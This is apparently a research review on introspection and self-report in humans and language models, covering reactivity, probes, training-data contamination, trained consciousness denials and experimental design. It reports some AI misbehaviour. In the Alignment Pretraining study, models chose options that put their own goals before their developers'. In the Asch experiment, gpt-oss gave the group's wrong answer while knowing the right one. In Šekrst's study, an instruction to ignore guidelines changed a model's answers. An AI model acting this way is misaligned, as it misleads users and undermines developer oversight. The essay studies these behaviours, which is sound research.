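In Berry and Broadbent's sugar factory task, instructions improved people's control of the factory only if they also had to talk through their decisions, so the talking affected the performance it described. Psychologists call it reactivity when asking for a report on a state or process changes that state or process. The report may then correctly describe a person's state as she answers but not her state before she was asked.

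### Thinking aloud and explaining

Ericsson and Simon argued that reactivity depends on what the report requires. Someone who says "three hundred and fifteen" while multiplying 17 by 45 is only saying a number she already has in mind. Someone thinking aloud about where to put a sofa has to turn a mental picture into words, which takes effort but doesn't give her anything new to think about. They predicted that thinking aloud in either way would slow people down slightly at most and wouldn't change the course of their thinking.

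Other instructions give people something new to think about. In studies of commentary driving, drivers report every hazard they see, so they have to keep checking whether what they notice is a hazard. Someone who has to explain her moves in a game must look for reasons, including some she may never have considered. Ericsson and Simon added that people can pick up hints from a question about what matters in a task, and that they may do later trials differently so that they have an answer ready.

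In 2011, Mark Fox, Ericsson and Ryan Best tested the theory by combining 94 studies that compared people who spoke during a task with people who worked silently. Across nearly 3,500 participants, thinking aloud had almost no relation to performance (r = −.03), but describing or explaining one's thoughts and actions improved it. Every kind of report tended to slow people down.

This is good evidence for the distinction, but it concerns average performance, and people can reach the same score in different ways. Some experiments have found that verbalising makes people worse at recognising faces or at solving problems that need a sudden insight. Ericsson (2002) attributed the face results to procedures that prescribe what people put into words instead of letting them voice their thoughts freely. That may be right, but critics can test the theory only if researchers decide which procedures count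 as thinking aloud before they see the results.

The best-known evidence that explaining can do harm is Wilson and Schooler's *Thinking too much* (1991). In the first study, 49 students gave their preferences for brands of strawberry jam, and those who analysed why they felt as they did agreed less with experts' ratings than those who did not. In the second, 243 students chose college courses. Some analysed their reasons and others evaluated every attribute of every course, and both groups' choices matched expert opinion less well than a control group's.

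Wilson and Schooler suggest two mechanisms. Looking for reasons can draw people's attention to poor criteria, which they then use to choose. Evaluating many attributes can make the options seem more alike.

A student who disagrees with experts about jam isn't necessarily mistaken, though. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) acknowledge that a changed attitude may even be better informed. They therefore judged students' choices by the students' own later satisfaction instead. Students who thought about their reasons before choosing a poster to take home were less satisfied with it three weeks later.

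All these studies compare groups, because researchers can't observe what a student who was asked a question would have chosen without it. If she rates the jams silently and then again with reasons, the first tasting and rating could affect the second. A group's totals can also stay the same while individual students switch jams in opposite directions.

### What a later question can change in a model

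An experimenter can restart a model from the same point in a conversation any number of times, adding a question to one copy of the conversation and letting another continue without it. Any difference between the copies, apart from those caused by rounding and random word choice, must come from the added text.

In the transformers behind most chatbots, each token can use information only from itself and earlier tokens, a restriction known as causal attention. A question therefore can't change the activations the model has already computed for earlier text, but it can change which of them the model uses next, and so what it computes afterwards.

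Suppose the values 4 and 0 are stored at two earlier tokens along some direction. An attention head multiplies each value by a weight and adds the results. If the next message leads the head to weight them equally, the sum is 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0 = 2. If a question leads it to use weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the sum is 3.6. The stored values are still 4 and 0, but later layers receive a different number.

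A question announced in advance, by contrast, can alter the state as it forms. If the prompt begins "Afterwards, say how much the price mattered", that instruction can influence how the model processes everything that follows. Any question that stays in the conversation can likewise influence how the model processes later messages. People who are told to watch how they choose, like Morris and colleagues' participants, can also prepare for a question.

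### Asking models to rate their states

In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) used copied conversations to test whether asking a model to rate its state changes that state. They studied eight Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each model gave ten replies in each of 100 conversations with another model that played the user.

Martorell and Bianchi trained four probes on each model, for wellbeing (sad or happy), interest (bored or interested), focus (distracted or focused) and impulsivity (planning or impulsive). To train the wellbeing probe, for example, they compared activations from answers the model wrote when instructed to be sad with activations from answers it wrote when instructed to be happy. The probes' names describe the text used to train them, and Martorell and Bianchi take no position on whether models have experiences.

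After each reply, they added a question to a copy of the conversation, such as "Hey, could you rate how happy you are right now, from 0 to 9?", and told the model to output only the number. They calculated the rating as the average of the ten digits, weighted by the probability the model gave each one. If a model gives 5 a probability of 70% and 6 a probability of 30%, its rating is 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 6 = 5.3. The original conversation then continued without the question.

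To measure the question's effect, they read the probe at the first token of the model's answer and at the first token of its next reply in the original conversation, which follows the user's real message instead of the question. The shift is the difference between the two average readings, divided by the standard deviation of the readings without the question.

Asking for a report caused a median shift of 3.1 standard deviations. In a normal distribution, only about one reading in a thousand is that far above the average. But asking how long the previous reply was, without mentioning any internal state, caused the same median shift.

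| Probe | Shift after a question about the state | Shift after a question about length | Correlation between successive replies | Correlation after a question about the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | −2.81 | −2.85 | .58 | .17 |
| Interest | −5.27 | −5.23 | .53 | .16 |
| Focus | −1.10 | −1.44 | .57 | .00 |
| Impulsivity | +2.96 | +2.74 | .41 | .13 |

The figures are averages over the eight models. The correlations show how much the differences between conversations remain when the question is asked. Normally, if the probe reading is high at the start of one reply, it also tends to be high at the start of the next. A reading taken at the start of the answer to the question is a poor predictor of what the next reading would have been.

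The ratings followed the probe much more closely after the question than before it. Where the association was positive and significant, the probe reading averaged over the previous reply explained 2.0% of the variation in ratings, and the reading after the question explained 13.6%. Part of this increase may be circular. The later reading comes from the same computation that produces the rating, and Martorell and Bianchi note that the probe may be detecting the rating itself. Even after the question, a rating was most strongly associated with the probe for its own concept in only 9 of 32 combinations of model and concept.

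The results are good evidence that the state just before a rating can differ greatly from the state the model would otherwise have been in, but much weaker evidence that self-report causes the difference. All six questions used the same template and shifted the probe readings by similar amounts, so the cause may be the request for a single digit. The probes were trained on prose and may simply give unusual readings when the model is about to write "5". A question such as "How many days are there in a week?", with the same demand for a single digit, would show whether asking for a rating matters.

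### Whether the rating uses the earlier state

The question leaves the activations for the previous reply unchanged, so a model could still attend to them when it answers. Martorell and Bianchi tested whether it does in Llama 3.2 3B by adding or subtracting a probe's direction in different parts of the text. The table shows how far this moved the rating, in points on the 0-to-9 scale.

| Concept | Steering throughout | Steering only before the question | Steering from the question onwards |
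|---|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | 0.46 | −0.01 | 0.47 |
| Interest | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.64 |
| Focus | 2.75 | 0.81 | 1.86 |
| Impulsivity | 1.54 | 0.04 | 1.36 |

Steering the model before the question moved the probe readings over the previous reply by 9 to 16 standard deviations but barely changed three of the four ratings. The ratings apparently depended little on the model's earlier state. The wellbeing result is the least informative, because steering along 7 of 20 random directions moved that rating more than steering along the probe's direction did.

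Asking the model how it had felt while writing its last reply didn't help much either. This strengthened the association between its rating and the earlier probe reading by at most 0.05 standard deviations of rating per standard deviation of the probe.

This may not apply to other models or other states. The steering comparison used one small model, and all the models ran in a compressed form that may affect both probes and ratings. In *Latent Introspection*, an injection that ended before the question still affected a larger model's answers. Martorell and Bianchi also cite work by Kumaran and colleagues, who found that models form a representation of their confidence while answering and keep it until someone asks for it. The timing of the question doesn't always make a difference, since Ferrara's models failed to name the pain state whether the question came during or after the steering.

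According to Martorell and Bianchi, Zhang and colleagues found that removing a request for a confidence rating from a multiple-choice prompt barely changed the probabilities of the answers. Asking for a report before a model answers can therefore leave the behaviour being reported almost unchanged, at least when the report is a confidence rating.

### A branching experiment

Martorell and Bianchi never left a question in the conversation, so they could not see whether it changed what the model did later. Experimenters could test this by training a model to choose flats by known weights for noise and price, as Plunkett and colleagues did for other choices, and then checking whether a question makes the model follow those weights less closely. The weights would be a better standard than expert opinion about jam, because they would describe the model's own preferences.

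The model would read descriptions of two flats, and the experimenters would save the conversation before it chose. They would then continue it in four ways:

- The model chooses immediately.
- It says what it is currently considering, then chooses.
- It explains how much noise and price matter to it, then chooses.
- It answers a neutral question about the wording of the descriptions, then chooses.

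The three added questions should have the same number of tokens and require answers of the same length and format. Any added text gives the model more to attend to and moves the choice further from the descriptions, and the neutral question is there to measure that effect. The final request to choose should be identical in every branch. Before comparing anything else, the experimenters should confirm that the activations for the descriptions match across branches, apart from rounding differences.

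The experimenters could measure each choice by its log odds, log(P(A)/P(B)), where A and B are the flats. Suppose these are 1.0 with no question, 0.8 after the neutral question and 0.2 after the explanation, so the model chooses flat A 73%, 69% and 55% of the time. The explanation lowers the log odds by 0.8, but the neutral question lowers them by 0.2, so only 0.6 is specific to explaining. They can calculate this for each pair of flats, so they would notice if explaining pushed some choices towards A and others towards B.

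If explaining has an effect, the model may be responding to the words it has just written. To test this, the experimenters could keep the question but replace the model's answer with one that gives price more weight. If the model's choices then depend more on price, the written reasons are influencing them, much as Wilson and Schooler proposed for their students. If the effect stays the same whatever the answer contains, the question is the more likely cause.

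Two more branches would announce the question before the descriptions, one asking about noise and price and the other about wording. The activations for the descriptions can then differ, and the experimenters could check whether the model already represents noise or price more strongly in the first branch as it reads.

| Result | What it would show about the model |
|---|---|
| Later activations change but the choice doesn't | The question displaces the state without affecting this decision |
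| All the questions change the choice equally | The added exchange matters, not the request for a self-report |
| Only explaining changes the choice | Ericsson and Simon's distinction holds for this model and task |
| Explaining and reporting current considerations both change it | Even the milder report is reactive |
| Only the announced question about noise and price changes it | Preparing to report changes how the model processes the flats |

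None of these results would settle the dispute about people. Ericsson and Simon's prediction depends on a short-term memory that holds only a few items, whereas the model can attend to the full descriptions again when it makes its choice. If explaining were the only kind of report that changed that choice, the model would match their prediction without sharing the mechanism they proposed. A different result wouldn't refute their account of people either.

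The model's record of the flats also stays fixed while it answers, but a student's memory of a jam may change as she talks about it. The experiment on the model could therefore show that giving reasons is enough to change a choice even when the record of the options stays the same, but not whether the students' memories stayed the same too.

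## Models that have read the human literature

A language model's training data may well include *Thinking too much*, which reports Wilson and Schooler's jam-tasting experiment, along with textbook summaries and student essays on the same finding. If the model explains its preferences and then chooses badly, it may be reproducing the published result. The students who tasted the jam could not have done this, because the paper had not yet been written.

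Contamination is the influence on a model's reports of training text about introspection, about experiments on it or about AI systems. It can happen in four ways:

- The model recognises a published experiment and gives the published result.
- It doesn't recognise the experiment but knows how people usually answer such questions.
- Its developers trained it on example conversations that tell it how to describe itself.
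- It has read the papers on concept injection, including examples of successful answers.

### Recognising the experiment

According to *Machine Psychology* (2023), many researchers give models the exact wording of published studies. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) tested how much it matters whether a model recognizes an experiment, using Solomon Asch's conformity experiment among others. Asch's participants said which of three lines matched another line in length, after several actors had all given the same wrong answer. People go along with the actors about a third of the time.

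Bose gave models the same task with scripted answers from other participants. The prompt either named the Asch experiment or presented the task as routine. The task used either lines or strings of invented symbols.

| Model | Task | Followed the group, experiment not named | Followed the group, experiment named |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B | Lines | 0% | 83.3% |
| gpt-oss-120B | Invented symbols | 0% | 39.2% |
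| Llama 3.3 70B | Lines | 0% | 0.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Invented symbols | 0% | 0% |

In answers that followed the group, gpt-oss sometimes stated the correct line and then gave the group's answer instead, so it hadn't just misjudged the lines. Naming the experiment may have led the model to recall what Asch's participants did, or the model may have taken the words "conformity experiment" as an instruction to conform. Bose proposes to separate these explanations by giving the task a wrong label, such as the name of a study on a different bias, but has not yet run that test. The model may also have recognised the task in the unnamed condition, since the 0% result there shows only that any recognition didn't change its answers.

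The usual remedy is to change the materials, and in one case this worked as intended. When the prompt named the experiment and told Llama 3.3 70B to value group harmony, the model followed the group on 46.2% of trials with lines but only 3.8% of trials with symbols. The model seems to have remembered the textbook version with lines, although the symbols were also harder for the Llama models to match.

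In another experiment, changing the materials had the opposite effect. People tend to prefer a certain outcome to a gamble when a problem describes gains, and the gamble when it describes losses. When the prompt included the experiment's name and the textbook problem, gpt-oss chose the certain outcome 99.4% of the time for gains and 37.5% for losses, a difference of about 62 percentage points. With an invented problem, the difference grew to 79 points. Without the name, it was about 2 points for both problems. The model couldn't have memorised an answer to the invented problem, but it may have learned what this kind of experiment is supposed to show. Bose used only one problem of each kind, so the increase from 62 to 79 points may be due to the particular problems.

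Altered items can also change what the experiment measures. When Bose put a misleading number in general-knowledge questions, it did not affect gpt-oss's answers. When the questions were about invented commodities, the model gave almost exactly that number as its answer. This could be a bias that familiar facts had hidden in the general-knowledge questions, but the number was also the only information the model had about the commodities. *R.U.Psycho?* (2025) has a similar problem. It rewrote the trolley problem, in which someone can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of several, as a choice about a crashing aeroplane. Most models' answers were inconsistent with their answers to the classic version. The models may have learned a standard answer about trolleys, or they may treat aeroplanes differently.

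Bose tested only gpt-oss in most of its experiments, and none of the experiments asked a model about its internal states. The closest parallel in research on self-reports is Lindsey's prefill experiment. The Claude models in that experiment usually disowned the inserted word, so they weren't copying choice blindness, the best-known human result.

### Knowing how people answer

A model can also match human results without recognising an experiment. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) cites a large replication project in which GPT-4 reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects in published psychology experiments. Its effects were often larger than people's, and it sometimes showed an effect where the original study had found none. Reciting published results wouldn't produce these differences. GPT-4 may have answered as people would expect participants to answer,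 much like Nisbett and Wilson's observers. Its answers may also vary less than people's, which would make small effects easier to detect.

Tests for memorised wording can miss this kind of knowledge. *Centaur* (2024), which trained a language model on data from many psychology experiments, checked whether the original model had memorised the experimenters' prompts. A model that has memorised a passage can predict the rest of it almost perfectly after a few words, and the check found no such jump in accuracy. But it covered the text only up to the first human choice, so a model could pass it and still know what people usually choose.

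Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, tested 21 models on four questionnaires about personality, values and morality. When asked for an item by its number, the models gave answers that were on average no closer to the real item than a short definition of the trait was. Yet they nearly always identified which trait an item measured, and many could choose the answer that would produce a requested score.

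Han and colleagues count all of this as contamination. That seems too strong, since a model can infer that "I see myself as someone who is reserved" measures extraversion without having seen the item before. But researchers face the same problem either way, because the model can infer what the questionnaire is for and answer accordingly.

### Where the standard denial comes from

Chatbots asked whether they are conscious often reply that, as AI language models, they have no feelings. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, traced this answer through two families of small open models, Pythia and OLMo 2. Pythia's developers trained it on text collected before chatbot transcripts were common. OLMo 2's pretraining text included some transcripts, and its developers released a copy of the model after each stage of post-training. Šekrst collected about 90,000 continuations, most of them from 66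 copies saved during pretraining, and counted phrases in four bodies of training text.

| Occurrences per billion tokens | Pythia's pretraining text | Text similar to OLMo 2's pretraining text | Example dialogues | Preference pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "as an AI language model" | 0 | 0.28 | 2,664 | 4,907 |
| "I don't have feelings" | 2.4 | 2.9 | 175 | 203 |
| "I don't have time" | 226 | 366 | 106 | 165 |

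The example dialogues and preference pairs are the curated material that developers use in post-training. The figures for preference pairs include both the answers that training favours and the ones it discourages, so they don't show which way training on those pairs pushed the model.

OLMo 2 learned to deny having feelings from training on dialogues after pretraining. Šekrst had expected it to learn this from the transcripts in its pretraining text. To test this, Šekrst gave the model the words "As an AI language model, I don't have" and compared the probabilities of six possible next words. At the end of the main pretraining run, the probability of "access" was 96% and that of "feelings" was 0.13%. After training on the dialogues, which contain only about 0.65 billion tokens against 4 trillion in pretraining, the probability of "feelings" was 25%. Preference training then reduced the share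 of yes answers to plain questions about the model's nature, such as whether it was conscious, from 25.2% to 12.4%.

Even after this training, the model's answer depended on how Šekrst asked. It denied being conscious in 23 of 25 answers to the plain question. When told to ignore its guidelines, it claimed to be conscious in 19 of 25 answers. When asked to write a diary entry as itself, it described a human day, with walks by the river and birdsong, in 24 of 25 entries.

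The chat format also had a strong effect. The text a chatbot processes includes markers, invisible to the user, that show whose turn it is. Šekrst ran the same tests with and without these markers.

| Answer | Before post-training, no markers | Finished model, no markers | Finished model, with markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes to plain questions about its nature | 30.0% | 32.4% | 8.0% |
| Denial when the prompt says it has no inner life | 53.6% | 48.8% | 92.0% |

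Without the markers, the finished model answered these questions much as it had before post-training. The difference may arise partly because text without markers is unfamiliar to a chat model. The percentages are better suited to comparing conditions than to estimating absolute rates, because Šekrst classified answers by word patterns and usually counted any answer containing "no" as a denial.

Šekrst concludes that trained denials are no better as evidence than trained affirmations. Annotators who choose between two answers can't see the model's internal states, so they would reward the same denial whether it was true or false. Both the denial and a "Yes, I am conscious" given after a user tells the model to drop its guidelines are evidence about the training dialogues rather than about whether the model is conscious. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential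 Processing* (2025) concedes that the claims of experience it elicited from models could draw on human self-descriptions in the training text. It adds that nobody knows how often models would make such claims if developers hadn't trained them to deny consciousness.

The models in Šekrst's study had 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters, far fewer than the open models researchers use for concept injection. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) looked for denials in 115 models, and Šekrst cites it as evidence that the habit is stable across many companies' products. But a test of finished models can't show at which stage they acquired the habit. Šekrst's explanation is therefore well supported for one small model and plausible for the others.

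Finding the source of a sentence doesn't prove that no internal state contributes to it. As Šekrst points out, people also learn to talk about feelings from others. For people, though, researchers have independent evidence that reports change with internal states, for example with the intensity of a stimulus.

### Whether the models had read about concept injection

Lindsey first published the concept-injection results online on 29 October 2025. Claude Opus 4.1 couldn't have learned its answers from the paper, because Lindsey tested the model before writing about it. Several open models in later studies couldn't have either, because they came out before the paper did. Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024 and gives its training cut-off as December 2023. Google released Gemma 3 in March 2025 and gives its cut-off as August 2024.

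These dates rule out only the paper itself from Gemma's training text. Researchers were already publishing work on steering vectors in 2023. In May 2024, Anthropic let the public talk to a version of Claude that it had steered to be obsessed with the Golden Gate Bridge, and Gemma's training text could include discussions of that model. Lindsey's prompt also explains that a researcher can inject thoughts, so even a model trained on no text about the subject would have a rough guide to what a successful answer looks like.

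A model with a later cut-off could have been trained on the paper, but the cut-off date doesn't show that it was. A release date after October 2025 is even weaker evidence, because developers may have collected the training text much earlier. If the developers publish that text, as OLMo's developers do, researchers could search it for phrases such as "injected thought", as Šekrst did for the denial.

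A model couldn't easily pass Lindsey's test just by having read the paper. If it knew the paper's 50 words and guessed one each time, it would be right on 2% of trials, and it would also claim injections on trials that had none. But reading the paper might help a model report something it really detects, as the informative document did for Qwen in *Latent Introspection*. If a newer model outperforms Opus 4.1, it may simply understand the task better. Researchers could reduce this difference in understanding by putting the same full explanation in every model's prompt.

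### Filtered and older training text

Perez and Long (2023), in *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports*, anticipated many of these problems. They asked whether self-reports could ever be evidence that an AI system has morally important states such as pain. They thought current models' reports were not evidence of this, because those reports reflect human writing and the preferences of human raters.

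Perez and Long suggested removing documents with words such as "consciousness" and "feel" from the training text. The resulting model might not be able to discuss consciousness at all, and it would probably be worse at ordinary tasks because so much human writing mentions feelings. A less disruptive option is to keep the documents but tag them as likely to distort self-reports, then put the opposite tag in front of every question. The tagged documents may still affect the answers, since the model uses the same weights for both kinds of text. Perez and Long also recommended leaving self-reports about consciousness and feelings out of training on human ratings. Šekrst's counts suggest that this last measure would do most to prevent the standard denial if it were extended to the example dialogues.

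Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, filtered text on a large scale for a different purpose. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without documents about AI, then described situations to the models and asked what an AI assistant would do. Models trained with the documents chose the option the researchers considered misaligned, such as putting their own goals before their developers', 45% of the time, compared with 31% for models trained without them. Adding invented documents about well-behaved AI systems lowered the rate to 9%, and some of this difference remained after post-training.

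This is good evidence that training on text about AI changes how a model acts when told that it is an AI. It doesn't show whether such training changes reports of internal states. Researchers could test this by injecting the same concepts into the filtered and unfiltered models, but these models may be too small to detect injections reliably. Their post-training dialogues could also bring back the self-descriptions that filtering removed.

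Training only on old text removes more. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a 7.24-billion-parameter model on text from before 1913. They also restricted its instruction training to vocabulary from historical documents. Unless later text slipped through, the training data contains nothing about Asch, choice blindness or chatbots. The model would still learn how people describe their own minds, since many novels and diaries, as well as William James's *The Principles of Psychology*, predate 1913.

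A historical model's answers might be hard to use, though. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compared how well models represent the English-speaking world between 1831 and 1930. Models trained only on historical text did best when judged by the probabilities they gave to possible answers, but commercial models wrote better free-form answers. Experimenters should therefore ask a historical model to choose between fixed answers rather than to describe its state.

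### Training on questions with known answers

Perez and Long also proposed training models to answer questions about themselves that researchers can check, such as how accurately they answer questions on a topic or whether they have a neuron for a certain feature. If a model then correctly answered new kinds of checkable questions, its answers about pain might deserve some weight.

They would also train a control model only on questions about the world, to separate what the first model learned about itself from what it had read. Suppose the first model gives a 60% probability to the answer that it feels pain and the control gives 50%. The first model's odds are 1.5 to 1 and the control's are 1 to 1, so training on questions about itself raised the odds by a factor of 1.5. This comparison cancels much of the influence of human writing, which both models have read. It doesn't rule out that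 the training just made the first model more likely to say yes to questions about itself.

Several later experiments used versions of this training. Perez and Long co-authored one of them, Binder and colleagues' *Looking Inward*. Plunkett and colleagues' models improved even on characters left out of the training on reports, but Ferrara's models almost never named directions that were missing from their training. Training on checkable questions can therefore improve reports on new cases of the same kind without giving a model a general ability to report its states. Whether success on such questions justifies trusting a model's reports about pain remains a matter of judgement, because nobody has a correct answer to score those reports against.

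The training may also change the state that the model reports. Perez and Long give the example of a company that rewards a chatbot both for honesty and for saying that it has a certain preference. The chatbot can satisfy both demands only by acquiring the preference.

*The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) uses filtering to make fine-tuning easier to interpret. It taught models five self-conceptions, using 1,200 short dialogues for each, and used another model to check that no dialogue implied a preference, an intention or an experience. If a model later expresses a preference, it can't have copied that preference from these dialogues, but it may have learned from its earlier training what an entity of that kind usually wants.

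### Planted states and known circuits

Comșa and Shanahan asked about sampling temperature partly because people have nothing like it, so a model can't answer by imitating human self-descriptions. But the model can still use what it has read about temperature in language models. Choosing the state at random removes that advantage too, because a model can't learn from its reading which concept an experimenter will inject, or which random weights will determine Macbeth's preferences in condos.

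Random choice doesn't stop a model from following a script found in its training data or the prompt. Suppose an injection disturbs the model just enough to make it say yes, and the model then describes an intrusive thought that feels out of place, because that is how such answers usually go. The yes would be correct and the control trials would show no false alarms, but the description would come from the script.

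Experimenters could test for this with a version of Bose's wrong label. In the prompt, they could give one copy of the model an invented article reporting that injected thoughts seem faint and distant, and give another copy an article reporting that they seem loud and close. If the model detects injections equally often in both cases but its descriptions match whichever article it was given, the descriptions aren't evidence about the injection.

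Internal evidence can sometimes show which cause produced a yes. In Gemma 3 27B, for example, researchers can restore the gates behind the default no during an injection. If the model then stops saying yes, its answer depended on the gates being suppressed. If it still says yes, the answer may come from the script or from parts of the detection mechanism that researchers haven't found, since restoring the top gates never removed all the detections.

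Researchers could check Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 against the circuit it used, but they can't run this check where they don't know the circuit. Perez and Long suggest using influence functions, which estimate how an answer would change if a document were missing from the training text. These might show that a report of fear depends heavily on science fiction about robots. But a story can teach a model the word "fear" while something else determines when the model uses it.

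In one experiment, researchers built a direction from the difference between answers that affirmed consciousness and answers that denied it. Adding this direction made models more likely to claim consciousness. Šekrst objects that the direction may represent only a tendency to give one answer rather than the other. To show that the claim depends on the state it describes, researchers would have to identify that state by something other than the claims themselves.

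## Where human experimental designs mislead, and what model results say about people

A language model would be an unusual participant in a psychology experiment even if it had never read about one. Psychologists usually assume that a participant stays the same person from one trial to the next, and that different participants are separate samples. They also assume that instructions change what people report without changing the state they report on, and that brain damage can reveal which mental abilities are separate. These assumptions are only roughly true of people, and all four can fail for models.

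### What counts as the same subject

A psychologist who tests a person twice knows that both results come from the same subject. With a chatbot, the subject could be the weights, the weights together with a prompt, or the character the model plays in one conversation. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) warns that response patterns shift with the temperature, the wording of the prompt and updates to the model. In Šekrst's study, for example, the finished OLMo 2 model answered questions about its nature very differently with and without chat markers, although its weights were the same.

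Researchers who have the weights can compare two copies number by number. They can also run a fixed set of texts through both and compare the activations to detect changes in the software that runs the model. Outsiders can't do this with a commercial model, so if its answers change between March and June, the company may have replaced it. Probes can show how long a state lasts within a conversation. Martorell and Bianchi's probe readings were moderately correlated from one reply to the next, so a single reading is only a rough guide to the rest of the conversation.

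Models do have one advantage over human subjects. *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) points out that experimenters can clear the conversation between trials, so one trial doesn't influence the next.

### Five hundred answers from one model

Suppose an experimenter asks a model the same question 500 times and it answers yes 100 times. The rate is 20%, and the usual formula gives a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points. That margin is correct for this model, prompt and temperature, but it doesn't apply to models in general. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) uses the term pseudoreplication for treating such answers as if they came from different participants.

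Using several prompts helps less than the number of answers suggests, because answers to the same prompt tend to be alike. If n is the total number of answers, m the number per prompt and ρ the correlation between answers to the same prompt, the effective sample size is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With 10 prompts, 50 answers to each and a correlation of 0.5, the 500 answers are worth about 20 independent ones. The margin of error for generalising to other prompts is then about 17.5 points.

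The models in *Introspection or entropy?* differed so widely that 500 samples from just one of them could have shown a precise effect in either direction. Even different models aren't fully independent samples, since they often share training text and are sometimes derived from the same earlier model. When researchers have only a few models, *A validity-guided workflow* recommends describing those models and generalising over independently chosen test items instead.

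For a yes-or-no question, experimenters can read the model's probability of "yes" directly from one run instead of estimating it from 500 samples. They can then use the other 499 runs to test new prompts and concepts.

### Instructions that change more than the answer

Psychologists often tell people to be more or less cautious, expecting this to shift their criterion without changing their sensitivity (d′). Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, gave GPT-5 and two other models similar instructions. In one task, the model had to say whether the word "the" had been deleted from a sentence. Warning GPT-5 that one answer was risky made it avoid that answer, as intended, but one such warning also changed its d′ by 41%. Across all models and tasks, 4 of 27 comparisons showed a clear change in d′. Such instructions therefore usually work as they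 should, but experimenters need to check sensitivity each time.

In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, Szeider (2026) tested whether wording could change a reported state while the task stayed the same. Szeider calls a report semantically invariant if it stays stable when only the wording changes. Four commercial models had to submit data to a program that rejected every attempt and gave a new reason each time. With every action, the model had to describe its "current processing state" and rate it from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress).

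In one condition, the model could also use a tool described as clearing internal caches and resetting the system to a neutral state. The description suggested using the tool when the model noticed "elevated processing strain". It only returned a message saying the reset was complete. In the control condition, the model instead had a tool that reported all services were running normally.

No model ever completed the task, but ratings fell by an average of 1.17 points after a model used the relief tool.

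| Model | Drop after the relief tool | Drop after the neutral tool | Extra drop in a combined analysis (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.27 (−0.08 to 0.62) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.48 | 0.00 | 1.42 (1.05 to 1.79) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.52 | 0.30 | 1.24 (0.13 to 2.35) |
| Grok 4 | 1.38 | 0.57 | 0.77 (0.00 to 1.54) |

The effect of the relief wording is clear for Opus, borderline for Grok and not significant for GPT-5.1. Some of the drop may be due to timing, because the description invited models to use the relief tool when strain was high, and an unusually high rating tends to be followed by a lower one anyway. But timing doesn't easily explain why distress also rose less over whole sessions when the relief tool was available. Requiring the model to use each tool at random moments would show how much of the drop is due to timing.

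Szeider also told the models to base their ratings only on whether submissions were succeeding. Gemini's and Grok's ratings still fell. Opus stopped using the relief tool, and GPT-5.1 used it too rarely for a reliable comparison. Gemini's result also shows the sampling problem, because one run supplied 17 of its 45 observations, all with almost no change. Gemini's average drop was 1.71 points when every observation was weighted equally and 2.41 when each run was.

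Szeider tried to separate the effects of the tool's description and its message, and concluded that the description mattered more. But the supposedly neutral versions of both still mentioned a reset of the processing state, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the relief wording.

The state of the task stayed fixed, but the models' activations changed because they read the tool's message. Szeider therefore allows for two explanations. The models may have written what fitted the story, or the wording may have changed an internal state that they then reported correctly, as a placebo can reduce the pain a patient feels. In both cases the ratings are a poor measure of progress on the task. But the prompt asked about the models' processing state, not their progress, so the drop in ratings doesn't prove that the reports were false.

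Researchers could test this in an open model. They would first find a direction in the activations that distinguishes runs with rejected submissions from runs with accepted ones, without using the ratings. They would read it just before the model gives its rating, since asking for a number can shift probe readings. If the relief tool lowered the rating but not this reading, the rating wouldn't be tracking the state the probe measures. If both fell, they could restore the activation along that direction to its earlier level and see whether the rating rose again.

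### What lesions reveal

Neuropsychologists often infer that two abilities are separate when one patient has lost the first but kept the second and another patient shows the reverse. A classic example comes from aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. People with Broca's aphasia speak in short, effortful fragments, while people with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but make little sense.

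*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) looked for both Broca-like and Wernicke-like speech in 11 models. The researchers disabled attention heads while a model told the story of Cinderella or explained how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. They judged the output with a classifier they had trained mostly on transcripts of people with and without aphasia. They disabled more heads until the classifier gave the target type a probability above 50%, then restored any that weren't needed. This produced Broca-like speech in 15 of 22 cases and Wernicke-like speech in 17.

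These results don't establish that the models have separate parts for grammar and meaning, because the two lesions in a model typically shared about half their heads (a median of 54% of the smaller lesion). The search had also selected heads for their effect on one answer. On other prompts, the lesions still damaged language, but only 1 of 184 answers showed the intended type of damage. These findings count against the study's claim to have isolated language functions in discrete circuits.

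Steering worked better on new prompts. The researchers made each vector by subtracting the average activations for healthy speakers' transcripts from those for patients' transcripts. At least one of two experts recognised Broca-like speech in 44 of 76 answers steered towards it, compared with 13 of 77 steered towards Wernicke's aphasia. But the two vectors were nearly parallel, so this difference came from a small part of each.

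The measurements can also mislead. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) disabled components one at a time to compare the damage to reading and writing, then withdrew two of its measures. One had no fixed scale, and the other reflected a term shared by the reading and writing scores.

Crossed deficits don't require separate parts. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (Roll, Kries and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1993 study in which David Plaut and Tim Shallice produced them by damaging small networks that had no separate modules. Roll and colleagues also warn that a lesion can put a model into states it never encountered in training, so they treat lesions as a stress test, not as a way to determine what a component normally does.

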